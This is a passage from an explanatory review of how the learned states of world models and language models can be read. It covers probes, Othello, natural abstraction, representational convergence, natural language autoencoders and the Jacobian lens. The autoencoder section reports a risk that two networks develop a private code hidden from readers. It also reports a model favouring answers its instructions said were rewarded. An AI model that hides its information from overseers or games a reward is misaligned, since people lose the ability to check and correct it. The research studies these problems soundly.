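where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between neighbouring frames. Any latent coordinate is a mixture of a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. From one frame to the next, the linear part has correlation ρ, the quadratic part ρ² and the cubic part ρ³. At ρ = 0.9 these are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Every bit of nonlinearity therefore makes neighbouring states less alike and raises the loss. The best solutions are exactly those of the form Qz, where Q is a rotation or reflection.

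So the Gaussian regulariser rules out the spiral but still allows rotations. If the cart's position and velocity have the same spread, p and q, each divided by √2, are one permitted solution. A state with N numbers can rotate in N(N − 1)/2 independent ways, which is one for the cart and about 8.4 million for the largest states in the experiments, which had 4,096 numbers. Asking people which situations are similar cannot determine the rotation either, because rotations do not change the distances between states.

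A rotated state is good enough for some purposes. Linear probes work on it, and Klindt and colleagues proved that planning works equally well in it, provided the costs do not depend on direction. In simulations where their assumptions held, they recovered the true factors almost perfectly. However, the assumptions are demanding. Among worlds with independent factors and noise of this kind, the guarantee holds only for the Gaussian distribution.

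In a test on a simulated arm with two joints, a linear fit between the learned states and the true joint angles explained up to 95% of the variation when the researchers drew the angles from a Gaussian. When they used recordings of a trained agent reaching for targets, it never explained more than 50%. These recordings broke several assumptions at once, since the angles were not Gaussian and the two joints moved at different speeds. A household robot's data will look more like these recordings, because robots spend their time doing tasks rather than moving at random. The researchers suggest collecting training data through more random exploration.

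Angles also wrap around, so that 359° is next to 0°, which a Gaussian distribution can't represent. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to factors that lie on curved shapes. If the true states are spread evenly over a sphere, as the possible viewing directions of an object might be, and the model spreads its own states over the same sphere, it again recovers the true states up to rotations and reflections. Spreading them over the wrong shape distorts them, so designers have to know something about the shape of the world's factors in advance.

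The rotations remain when a model includes actions. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, studied models that predict the effect of an action, in worlds where that effect is linear. They found conditions under which training recovers both the state and its response to actions, but every rotated encoder, paired with a matching rotated predictor, reaches the same minimum loss. One condition is that the recorded actions vary enough in each situation. If some action varies very little in the data, a model can have a small training error but a much larger error in predicting what that action would do.

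A round cloud looks the same from every side, so its shape can't determine the rotation. Zheng and colleagues instead use the way observations depend on the latent numbers. Suppose the cart carries a ruler that shows only the position and a speedometer that shows only the velocity. In the coordinates x and v, each number affects one instrument, which makes two dependencies. In the coordinates p and q, each number affects both, which makes four. Their method, DSReg, estimates these dependencies from the data and picks the rotation that makes them as sparse as possible. They proved that the ideal version recovers every factor, up to order and sign, if no two factors affect exactly the same set of observed variables and their effects don't happen to cancel.

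On encoders trained from images, DSReg separated the factors as well as a rotation fitted with the correct labels did. All the tests used simulated or rendered scenes, and the method has not been tried on a physical robot. The researchers consider the condition mild because factors in the real world might not have identical effects. This seems doubtful for raw camera images, because the definition counts every pixel that a factor can ever affect. A cup and a knife that can each lie anywhere on a table will eventually affect the same pixels, and so will the left–right and front–back positions of a single cup. DSReg would then need observations that already separate the objects.

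Even a perfect result recovers only the factors that the theorem assumes, which may not be the ones people use. One person might describe the arm by its two joint angles and another by the position of its hand. The recovered numbers also have no names, although naming a few separate numbers is far easier than untangling mixed ones.

### Vague concepts

Suppose a probe reads the distance between a wine glass and the edge of the table perfectly. The robot's owner asks whether the glass will be near the edge, and the probe outputs 6 centimetres. Whether that counts as "near" depends on a cutoff that the state doesn't contain. People who label examples will disagree about the middle cases, and the same person may use different cutoffs for a glass and a book. A probe trained on their yes-or-no answers will place its cutoff somewhere between theirs, and two states that differ by a millimetre can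 get opposite descriptions.

The robot could report distances as numbers instead, but "cluttered" and "about to fall" have no agreed unit. Discrete states can hide this difficulty but do not solve it. In a room of 5 × 5 squares, "next to the door" is precise only because the designer has decided how large a square is.

### Uncertain agents

A world can have finitely many states while the agent's own state is continuous. Suppose a key is in either the left or the right drawer. The robot starts with a probability of 0.5 for each and has a sensor that is correct 80% of the time. If the sensor points to the left drawer once, the probability of "left" rises to 0.8, and a second such reading raises it to 0.94. With sensors of varying quality, any value between 0 and 1 can occur. A full belief about the earlier room, which has 2,400 states, consists of 2,399 independent numbers.

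Shai and colleagues found in 2024 that networks store beliefs in this way. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next symbol from a source with three hidden states. Each possible belief about the current state can be plotted as a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners. For this source, the beliefs that an ideal observer would hold while reading the symbols form a fractal inside the triangle. A linear map from the network's activations to the triangle reproduced this fractal, even though the network had received only the symbols.

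The result is encouraging for probes, since a linear probe was enough. But it also shows that it can be a mistake to look for a single state that the network represents as true. The sentence "the key is in the left drawer" could describe the state of a robot that gives this a probability of 0.8 or one that gives it 0.94, yet the two may act differently. For example, one might check the drawer first. Kim asks whether each latent state represents ambiguity or collapses it into one guess. Even if the state preserves the ambiguity, translating it into words can reduce it to one guess.

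### Errors over a rollout

The owner's questions are about the future, so the states to read are usually imagined ones. If the cart's encoder overestimates the velocity by 0.01, the predicted position is off by 0.5 after 50 steps. The error grows faster in systems where each step magnifies it. At 10% growth per step, it is multiplied by about 117 after 50 steps.

A model with discrete states and a correct transition table does not have this problem, because each step leads to the right entry. But if the table or the starting state is wrong, the model can jump to an entirely different situation.

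Drift in a continuous space can also make a probe less reliable. Researchers normally train probes on states the encoder produced from real observations. Far into a rollout, the predictor may produce vectors unlike any of these. The probe still gives an answer, but usually nobody has checked its accuracy on such vectors. *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the concepts a probe read from LeWorldModel's states became less accurate the further ahead the model predicted.

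### Whether discrete codes help

Short lists are easy to read, which is a reason to make learned states discrete, but discrete states can still be hard to interpret. In a common configuration of Dreamer, the sampled part of the state consists of 32 variables with 32 possible values each, while the rest, its memory, is continuous. The discrete part alone allows 32³² combinations, or about 10⁴⁸, and none of them has a name. As in Pong, only a tiny fraction will ever occur, but a robot in a real house will meet far more situations than a Pong player. Andreoni and colleagues note that the variables in learned discrete models generally have no meaning fixed in advance, so people still need probes to interpret them.

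Discrete variables can be as entangled as continuous ones, so a person cannot simply read such a code one variable at a time. Suppose a state has to record whether the robot holds the key and whether the vase is broken. It could use one bit for each. It could also use the first bit for the key and set the second to 1 when either the robot holds the key or the vase is broken, but not both. Both versions distinguish the same four situations, but in the second version neither bit stands for the vase. If the two facts are independent and equally likely to be true or false, a linear probe for the vase does no better than guessing. A person could ignore the bits and label all four situations, but could not do this for 10⁴⁸ situations.

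The alternative is to learn a small number of categories. Gomez, Quijano and Giraldo (2020), in *Learning Transferable Concepts in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this for simulated bodies, including the one-legged Hopper and the four-legged Ant. They first trained each agent on several tasks by ordinary methods. The Ant, for example, had to move quickly among walls and green targets, and different tasks rewarded it for seeking the targets or for avoiding them. Then they trained a classifier to sort the recorded states into a fixed number of groups so as to minimise

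I(S : A | group, task).

This is the information that the full state S adds about the agent's action A once the group and the task are known. If it is zero, the group contains all the information about the state that matters for choosing an action. Two states belong in the same group if the agent behaves the same way in both, whatever the task.

The Hopper's groups seemed to correspond to postures and movements such as a flexed leg, jumping and landing. The Ant's groups included a free path, a wall to the left, a wall to the right and a target straight ahead. In most comparisons, an agent that saw only the group learned the Ant's four tasks faster than an agent that saw the full state. Its final performance ranged from 4% better to 23% worse.

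Gomez and colleagues chose the names themselves. They coloured points by group on maps of the Ant's position and on a two-dimensional projection of the Hopper's states, then judged what the points of each colour had in common. They did not test whether other people would choose the same names or could use them to predict what the agent would do next. There is reason for caution because, as with the small Atari machines, states that look meaningful in a few examples may also cover others that do not fit.

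The Ant also had separate groups for close and distant walls. Nearness is a vague concept, and the method set the boundary between near and far where the agent's behaviour changes. An observer learns something useful about the Ant from that boundary, but a person asked whether the wall is near might put it somewhere else.

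## The view that learned states will contain human concepts anyway

When Gomez and colleagues sorted the Ant's states by behaviour, the groups included "wall to the left" and "free path", although nobody had given the classifier the concept of a wall. Some researchers expect this to happen generally. In their view, the world makes certain distinctions useful, so any capable learner will draw them, and people already have names for most of them. If they are right, a robot's owner can look for these concepts in the robot's states without changing how it learns.

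### Natural abstraction

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* starts from the fact that most details of a thing make no difference far away from it. A gear consists of a huge number of jostling atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only one number, the gear's angle. When balls bounce in a box, tiny uncertainties grow with each collision until nobody can predict the balls' exact positions and speeds. Only quantities that the collisions conserve, such as the total energy, still help with later predictions.

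Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims:

- *Abstractability*: for most physical systems, a short summary holds everything that matters far away.
- *Human compatibility*: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
- *Convergence*: learners of many different designs arrive at nearly the same summaries and reason with them.

Only experiments can settle the first two claims, because they are about the physical world and about people. Wentworth expects the third to need theorems as well. The eventual goal is an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that could list the natural concepts in any environment.

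Readers who replied to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* doubted the second and third claims. People have nearly identical brains, yet some ancient cultures had no concept of zero. Traditional Polynesian navigators steer by imagining a reference island that moves relative to the stars, an idea Western anthropologists struggled to understand. One reader distinguished a "useful" version of the hypothesis, in which short summaries work well, from a "unique" version, in which only one set of summaries is good. The many examples from science support the useful version, but alignment becomes much easier only if the unique version is true. Another reader thought "tree" was a better candidate for a natural abstraction than "justice", which probably depends partly on inherited social instincts.

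Wentworth replied that different minds can use different natural abstractions. For example, people on a tropical island may never need the concept of snow. But he claimed that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, so two people who both have a concept of snow cannot have slightly different versions of it. This would explain why children learn a word from a handful of examples. The claim is less convincing for "near" or "cluttered", where people do seem to have slightly different versions.

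### When one agent's concept must appear in another's

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turned part of the hypothesis into mathematics. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. Each variable has to account fully for the connection between the observations. When can Alice be certain that her variable Λ is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's happens to be? She can if Λ meets two conditions:

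- *Mediation*: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). For someone who knows Λ, neither observation says anything more about the other.
- *Redundancy*: H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0. H is entropy, a measure of remaining uncertainty, so each observation settles Λ by itself.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Suppose two photographs of the room with the vase are taken by different cameras on different days. Each shows whether the vase is broken, its condition doesn't change in between, and everything else, such as the light, varies independently between them. "Vase broken" is then a natural latent. Bob's variable has to explain why a broken vase in one picture goes with a broken vase in the other, so it must include whether the vase is broken, though it may also include much else.

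The conditions are also necessary. Bob could use all of X₁ or all of X₂ as his variable, since either one trivially accounts for the connection. Alice's concept must therefore be recoverable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The theorem still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes the median of each batch, meaning whether most flips were heads. If every bias is equally likely, the two medians differ only about 1.8% of the time. The majority result is therefore nearly redundant, and anyone who has worked out the bias can nearly always say what the majority was.

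The theorem has three gaps for a household robot. Natural latents don't always exist. An exact natural latent requires that both observations fix the same quantity and are otherwise independent. A proof that a looser kind of natural latent always implies an exact one had a fatal flaw, and the online version of *Natural Latents* withdraws it.

The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob predict the same things. A robot that models only its reward makes no predictions about photographs, so it can leave the vase out of its learned state without contradicting the theorem.

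The theorem guarantees that the information is in Bob's state, but not that anyone can easily read it, because "function" here means any function. The state could encode the vase in a spiral like the one that a linear probe failed to read on the cart, and the theorem would still hold.

### What one could do with a readable world model

Thane Ruthenis argues in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* that reading the world model would be enough for robust alignment, even if the system's goals and plans stayed unreadable. People care about abstract things such as vases and other people, but training usually has to score something easier to measure, such as camera images. If designers could find "vase" in the model, they could refer to the vase itself. They might then fine-tune the system towards the right concept. They could also keep only the world model and train a new policy on it,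 which would avoid any bad goals the old policy had picked up. With a better theory of agency, they could instead write the planning algorithm by hand.

Ruthenis gives two reasons to think such a model is achievable. One is the natural abstraction hypothesis. The other is that many other parts of the system, including its planner, have to use the world model, and they can only do so if it stores concepts in a consistent format. Someone who worked out that format could read the whole model at once instead of one concept at a time.

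Ruthenis concedes that language models don't clearly have such a unified store. After researchers edited one to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it wrote about the tower as if it stood there, but didn't mention it when asked about Rome. Ruthenis suspects that the unified model exists but hasn't been detected, or that it appears only in more capable systems. Dreamer's world model is a separate part by design, so this doubt matters less there. But Dreamer's policy and reward predictor learn to use whatever states the model produces, which favours a consistent format but not necessarily one that people would recognise.

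Even with a complete translation, the designers would have to choose the right concept to aim at. Ruthenis considers several, including human values and corrigibility (a system's tendency to let people correct it), and notes that human values may be too incoherent to correspond to anything definite in the model.

### The platonic representation hypothesis

The best-known evidence for convergence comes from comparing networks with each other. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of real things, and the paper compares images and sentences to those shadows.

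The numbers inside two networks are not directly comparable, so Huh and colleagues compared which inputs each network treats as similar. They took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, gave the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and found the ten nearest neighbours of each item in each model. The score is

average over all items i of |N_image(i) ∩ N_text(i)| / 10,

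where N(i) is the set of ten neighbours. Identical neighbourhoods score 1, and chance gives about 0.01. Better language models agreed more with vision models, and the score reached 0.16, meaning that 1.6 of ten neighbours matched on average. Huh and colleagues left open whether that is a lot. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, the more capable ones also resembled each other more.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why different networks might learn similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Networks also favour simple solutions, which narrows the choice further. The first reason resembles the result that the set of value-equivalent models shrinks as policies and functions are added.

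For one family of learners they could also describe the end point. A contrastive learner trains on pairs of observations and has to tell which pairs occurred close together. In an idealised world, its states come to satisfy

f(a) · f(b) ≈ log [P(a | b) / P(a)] + constant.

If saucers turn up eight times as often near cups as they do in general, the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 2.1. These frequencies are facts about the world, the same for pictures and words, so models that learn from either should end up with the same similarities. This argument requires every observation to reveal the full state of the world, which no caption does.

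Two networks can learn similar representations that don't match human concepts. In the most relevant result on that match, Huh and colleagues reproduced a finding that language models trained only on text arrange colours much as human perception does. They also warn that robotics has no standard way of representing world states and has not shown the same convergence.

### What later tests found

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can look more alike for reasons that have nothing to do with the world. States with more numbers resemble each other more by chance. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks offer more pairs to choose from. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, and repeated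 the whole comparison many times. If τ is the score that shuffled data exceed only 5% of the time, the corrected score is

max[(s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0].

The correction shrinks a raw score of 0.5 with τ = 0.4 to 0.17. On a standard measure of overall similarity, it reduced the correlation with the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but for shared neighbours the correlation stayed near 0.85. Models seem to be becoming more alike in which things they place close together, but not in how close. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) likewise argues that models come to share structure more than geometry. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), that study linked all the items into a network of shortest connections and found that larger models shared more of the links, though the trend was weaker when the links also had to match closely in length.

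Even shared neighbours may show only coarse agreement. In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbours may be any other vehicles, because there is nothing closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million. The agreement score between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, whereas scores for pairs of models of the same kind stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. With more candidates, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same make of car for the language model. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, agreement hardly changed with the size of the collection. The two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. Longer captions increased agreement only up to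 about 100 to 250 words. Among recent language models, agreement with vision models also levelled off as scores on reasoning and knowledge tests rose.

*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) partly disputes the levelling off. With detailed captions written by people, general knowledge had a correlation of 0.66 with agreement with vision models across 21 language models, including newer ones. The correlation stayed high when the captions were cut to a tenth of their length. Mathematical ability did not correlate significantly with agreement. The agreement scores passed 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. But these tests again used 1,024 items and ten neighbours, so they don't answer the objection about fine detail.

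*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) contains the newest theoretical result, which is stronger than anything in the original hypothesis. It proves that, under idealised conditions, joint-embedding models trained separately on images and on text learn the same states up to a rotation. The most important condition concerns which pairs of inputs the model is trained to represent similarly. If the pairs are two photographs of one scene, or two descriptions of it, the model keeps information about the scene. If they are two crops of one photograph, it may also keep the viewpoint and lighting, which no caption contains. A text model with 109 million parameters, trained on good pairs, scored 0.184 on the original test, compared with 0.154 for a language model with 72 billion parameters.

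Finding the rotation takes only k matched pairs for states with k numbers, if the states point in sufficiently different directions. A 384-number state would need 384 pairs. Needing so few examples would make it much easier to connect a robot's states to language.

However, the proof covers only models that compare two states directly, not those that predict one state from another, as a world model with actions does. Balestriero and LeCun themselves note that a world model acting through a camera has to track its viewpoint. A robot therefore needs some information that text models leave out.

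Nearly all this evidence also comes from photographs people took and sentences people wrote. One reader of Wentworth's post considered this good news, because a model that predicts English captions has to learn English concepts. The reliance on human data is also a reason to expect less agreement from a robot that learns mostly from its own sensors.

### Othello: black and white, or mine and theirs

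Researchers have to look inside a network to see whether it contains a particular concept. The classic case is a network for Othello, a game on a board of 8 × 8 squares. Players take turns to place a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network, similar to a language model, on 20 million random games, each written as a list of squares such as "A4". The training data included neither the board nor the rules. The trained network's preferred next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because the rate was still only 0.02% for a network trained without any of the games that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

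Li, Hopkins and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes were wrong 1.7% of the time, against about 25% on the untrained network. The trained network evidently encoded the board, but apparently in a complicated form.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that an Othello-playing model represents the board in a simple, linear form. Earlier work had missed this by testing whether each disc was black or white. They tested whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

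| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, theirs, empty | 99.6% |

The reason is the same as in the two-bit code for the key and the vase. Let m be +1 for a disc of the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. A disc is black exactly when m × t = +1. A linear probe can add m and t with any weights, but it can't multiply them. Its 75% accuracy is about what one would get by recognising the empty squares, roughly half of all cases, and guessing the colour of the rest.

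Othello is good evidence for the view that human concepts appear anyway. The network learned to represent the board accurately from lists of moves. "Mine" and "theirs" are ordinary human concepts, and they suit its task better than colours do because the same rule then applies on every turn. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the experiment with seven kinds of language model and again found evidence that they represent the board.

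But the first researchers still chose the wrong concept, even though they knew the rules of the game and could label every square perfectly. Anyone who had stopped at the linear probe would have concluded that the network had no readable representation of the board. Such mistakes will be harder to notice in a house, where nobody has a complete list of the relevant concepts.

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need the list in advance. It approximates each internal state z as a weighted sum of learned directions, z ≈ c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + …, and training penalises it for using more than a few non-zero weights at a time. People then look at when each direction is active and try to name it. In principle this could turn up "mine" before anyone thought of it. But the names are still human guesses, and the penalty favours short descriptions whether or not people can understand them.

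### Present or used

A successful probe shows that a state contains some information, but not that the system acts on it. For example, a model trained to reconstruct images stores the wallpaper's design, and a probe may read it perfectly even though the robot's policy may not use it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related worry about the platonic hypothesis, that correlation-based measures can't establish what a state represents. If a number in the state is high for vases and also for jugs in poor light, correlation alone doesn't establish whether it represents "vase" or "vase or dimly lit jug".

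An intervention tests for use by changing the state and watching what follows. Nanda and colleagues took the direction d that their probe had learned for, say, "mine" and added it to the network's internal state at every layer:

x′ = x + αd,

where α sets the size of the change. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Without the change, it made 2.72 errors per position on average, because it was still predicting for the old board. With the change it made 0.10. The earlier study had achieved much the same by a more laborious method, and its edits worked even for boards that no legal game can reach, which makes it unlikely that the network was just recalling similar games. Editing one layer alone is rarely enough, since later layers can bring back the old information from parts of the network that the edit didn't touch.

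Interventions also showed that a network may rely only partly on a concept it has learned. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network first updates its internal board and then works out the legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the right moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so the network may not need the complete board to find them. Editing the board still changed the late moves as expected, so the network probably uses both the board and a shortcut. A robot with two such routes could correctly report that a glass is full and still move as though it were empty.

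Much of the evidence on world models for control shows only whether information is present in the learned states. The probes of H-JEPA, the two-jointed arm and LeWorldModel tested for this, and looked mostly for positions and angles, which a simulator supplies as ready-made labels. Their results don't show whether a robot's states distinguish rubbish from a keepsake.

### Good predictions from an incoherent map

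A network's states can also contain a concept at each moment without forming a consistent whole. Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested for this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The networks' proposed turns were almost always legal, and a probe could read the current intersection from their states about nine times in ten.

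The researchers then tested whether the network treated two different routes to the same place as equivalent. If it had a real map, it would allow the same continuations after both. The network trained on shortest routes passed this test for only about one pair in ten. When the researchers reconstructed a street map from its outputs, the map included nonexistent streets that passed over other streets. Forcing a detour at 1% of the turns cut the share of valid routes from nearly all to about two-thirds.

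Training data made a large difference. A network trained on random routes handled detours far better, and the Othello network trained on random games did much better on the same kind of test than one trained on championship games. Robots mostly produce purposeful data, as taxi drivers do.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and other colleagues used a different test on a network that had learned to predict the orbits of simulated planets very accurately. When they trained it further to output the forces on the planets, its outputs implied a force law that was not Newton's and that changed from one sample of solar systems to another. They also found that Othello networks tended to treat different boards as alike if they allowed the same next moves, much as bisimulation merges states that differ only in ways that don't matter for the task.

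Li and colleagues' 2025 definition of a world model offers a partial reply. They focus on a network's internals and contrast this with the 2024 tests. On their definition, a network could contain a usable model of the current intersection and still combine it badly with other knowledge. Similarly, if a network fails to produce Newton's law after extra training, that doesn't prove it lacked the necessary information, only that it did not readily use it. But a robot's owner mostly asks about things that haven't happened yet, and answering those questions takes both a correct reading of the present state and a map that stays accurate when the robot leaves its usual route.

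## The view that states can be translated into words after training

A robot's owner could leave its world model unchanged and add a second system that describes the model's states in words. The robot would work as well as before, and the approach would also suit robots already in use. The descriptions might include things nobody thought to test for, whereas a probe covers only the concept its labels define.

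The most developed readers are for language models. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a vector of several thousand numbers for each token, and each layer of the network updates that vector. The model predicts the next token from the final version. Researchers call the intermediate versions activations. They are the model's latent states, since they summarise the text so far in whatever form helps predict what follows. A language model mostly takes in and produces words, so its states are probably closer to words than a robot's are. A reader that works on a language model may therefore not work on a robot.

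### Activation oracles

The most direct way to read an activation is to train another language model to answer questions about it. Karvonen and colleagues call this model an activation oracle. Suppose a conversation begins with an instruction to bring up a paradox from quantum mechanics. The oracle receives an activation from later in the conversation, but not the text, and must answer a question about what the assistant is doing. The researchers can check its answer because they know the instruction.

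This training covers only facts that researchers already know, and they have to hope that the oracle generalises to the rest. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the oracles' scores by 10%. One oracle, asked about an exchange on bypassing electronic locks, made up an explanation about memorable brand names. An oracle can also pick up an answer from the question itself. If someone asks whether the model takes the user to be Russian, the oracle can answer yes without using the activation.

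### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed a reader that needs neither questions nor known answers. An autoencoder compresses its input and tries to rebuild it from the compressed version. In their natural language autoencoder, the compressed version is text.

1. The *verbalizer* is a copy of the language model under study. Its prompt asks for a description of an activation h, with h itself inserted where one token would normally go. It writes a text z of up to about 500 tokens.
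2. The *reconstructor* is another copy, cut off at the layer that h came from. It reads z, but not h, and outputs a vector ĥ.
3. The loss is the squared distance between the two vectors, averaged over many activations: L = E[‖h − ĥ‖²].

If the description leaves out most of what h contains, the reconstructor should not be able to rebuild h. The researchers measure success by the share of variance explained,

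1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²],

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because the original model never had to process an activation in place of a token, so training begins with a warm start. The researchers cut off many texts at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each one, using a prompt that asked what a language model would be "thinking about" at the cut. The verbalizer learned to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor the activation from the summary. After this stage, the pair explained about 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance.

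The second stage is reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes descriptions of an activation, and each description receives the reward −‖h − ĥ‖². Training makes descriptions that allow a better reconstruction more likely, while a penalty limits how far the verbalizer's writing drifts. Meanwhile, the reconstructor keeps learning from the new descriptions. By the end of training, the explained variance was 0.6 to 0.8.

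Nothing in the loss requires the text to be true or even readable, so the two networks could develop a private code. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. The researchers checked the final versions for private codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

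### Editing a description

If a description captures something the model uses, then editing the description should show how to change the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written anything, the description already mentioned a rabbit, and the model's own second line ended in "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the real activation:

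h′ = h + α‖h‖ · (ĥ_edited − ĥ_original) / ‖ĥ_edited − ĥ_original‖,

where α sets the strength of the change. This worked about half the time, with results such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Other attempts produced odd lines like "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Since the edit put the word "mouse" into the description, it may simply have made the model more likely to say "mouse" anywhere. Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions revealed that even numbers earned a reward, and the model nearly always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, odd answers became much more common, even though the edit inserted no number. However, the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt and did not appear when the researchers used the model's public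 interface.

The descriptions have also helped researchers find faulty training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one case, Russian appeared in the descriptions well before the model wrote any, and even before the user's message mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. It is hard to think of a question to an activation oracle that would have led them to these examples.

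### False details

The descriptions often contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentions. The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstruction improved. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims repeated in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to determine whether a particular claim was true.

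Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for themes and use other methods to confirm what they find. They could measure these errors only because they had the original text to compare with. No such record exists for claims about what a model plans or suspects, and outside critics have questioned whether those explanations are true. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it can add a plausible inference that the activation does not contain. The specifics matter most to a robot's owner, but a description that is right about the theme, such as "the robot is carrying a drink", may be wrong about whether the glass is full.

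The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study, but a copy of a robot's world model, such as Dreamer, cannot write or read sentences. The warm start also needs a summary of each state, which is easy to produce when the state comes from a text, but for a robot someone would have to describe what was happening in the room. The loss would work for any vector, so the method might still be possible with a separate language model and enough recordings with written descriptions.

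### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) presents the Jacobian lens, another tool from Anthropic for reading activations. It needs no training and no second language model. In three steps, it calculates which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

1. For an activation h at layer ℓ and token position t, calculate how a tiny change in each of its numbers would change each number in the final layer, at the same position or any later one, t′. The table of these effects is called a Jacobian matrix.
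2. Average these matrices over many positions and 1,000 texts:

   J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t].

   The averaging removes effects that are peculiar to one text and keeps the general tendency to make the model say certain words.
3. To read a new activation, multiply it by J_ℓ and then by W_U, the matrix the model itself uses to give every token in its vocabulary a score:

   lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

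   Here "norm" rescales the vector and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities.

Sorting the tokens by score gives a ranked word list. For the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes "spider", a word that appears in neither the sentence nor the answer. The matrix W_U J_ℓ also gives each token a direction in activation space, so researchers can swap one concept for another. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the intended answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, applied the lens to a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, and "spiders" ranked first in three of its 34 layers.

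### How much of a state the words cover

At any one position, only about 25 word directions are active at a level above chance. Gurnee and colleagues approximated each activation by a combination of these directions. The combination never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions would explain.

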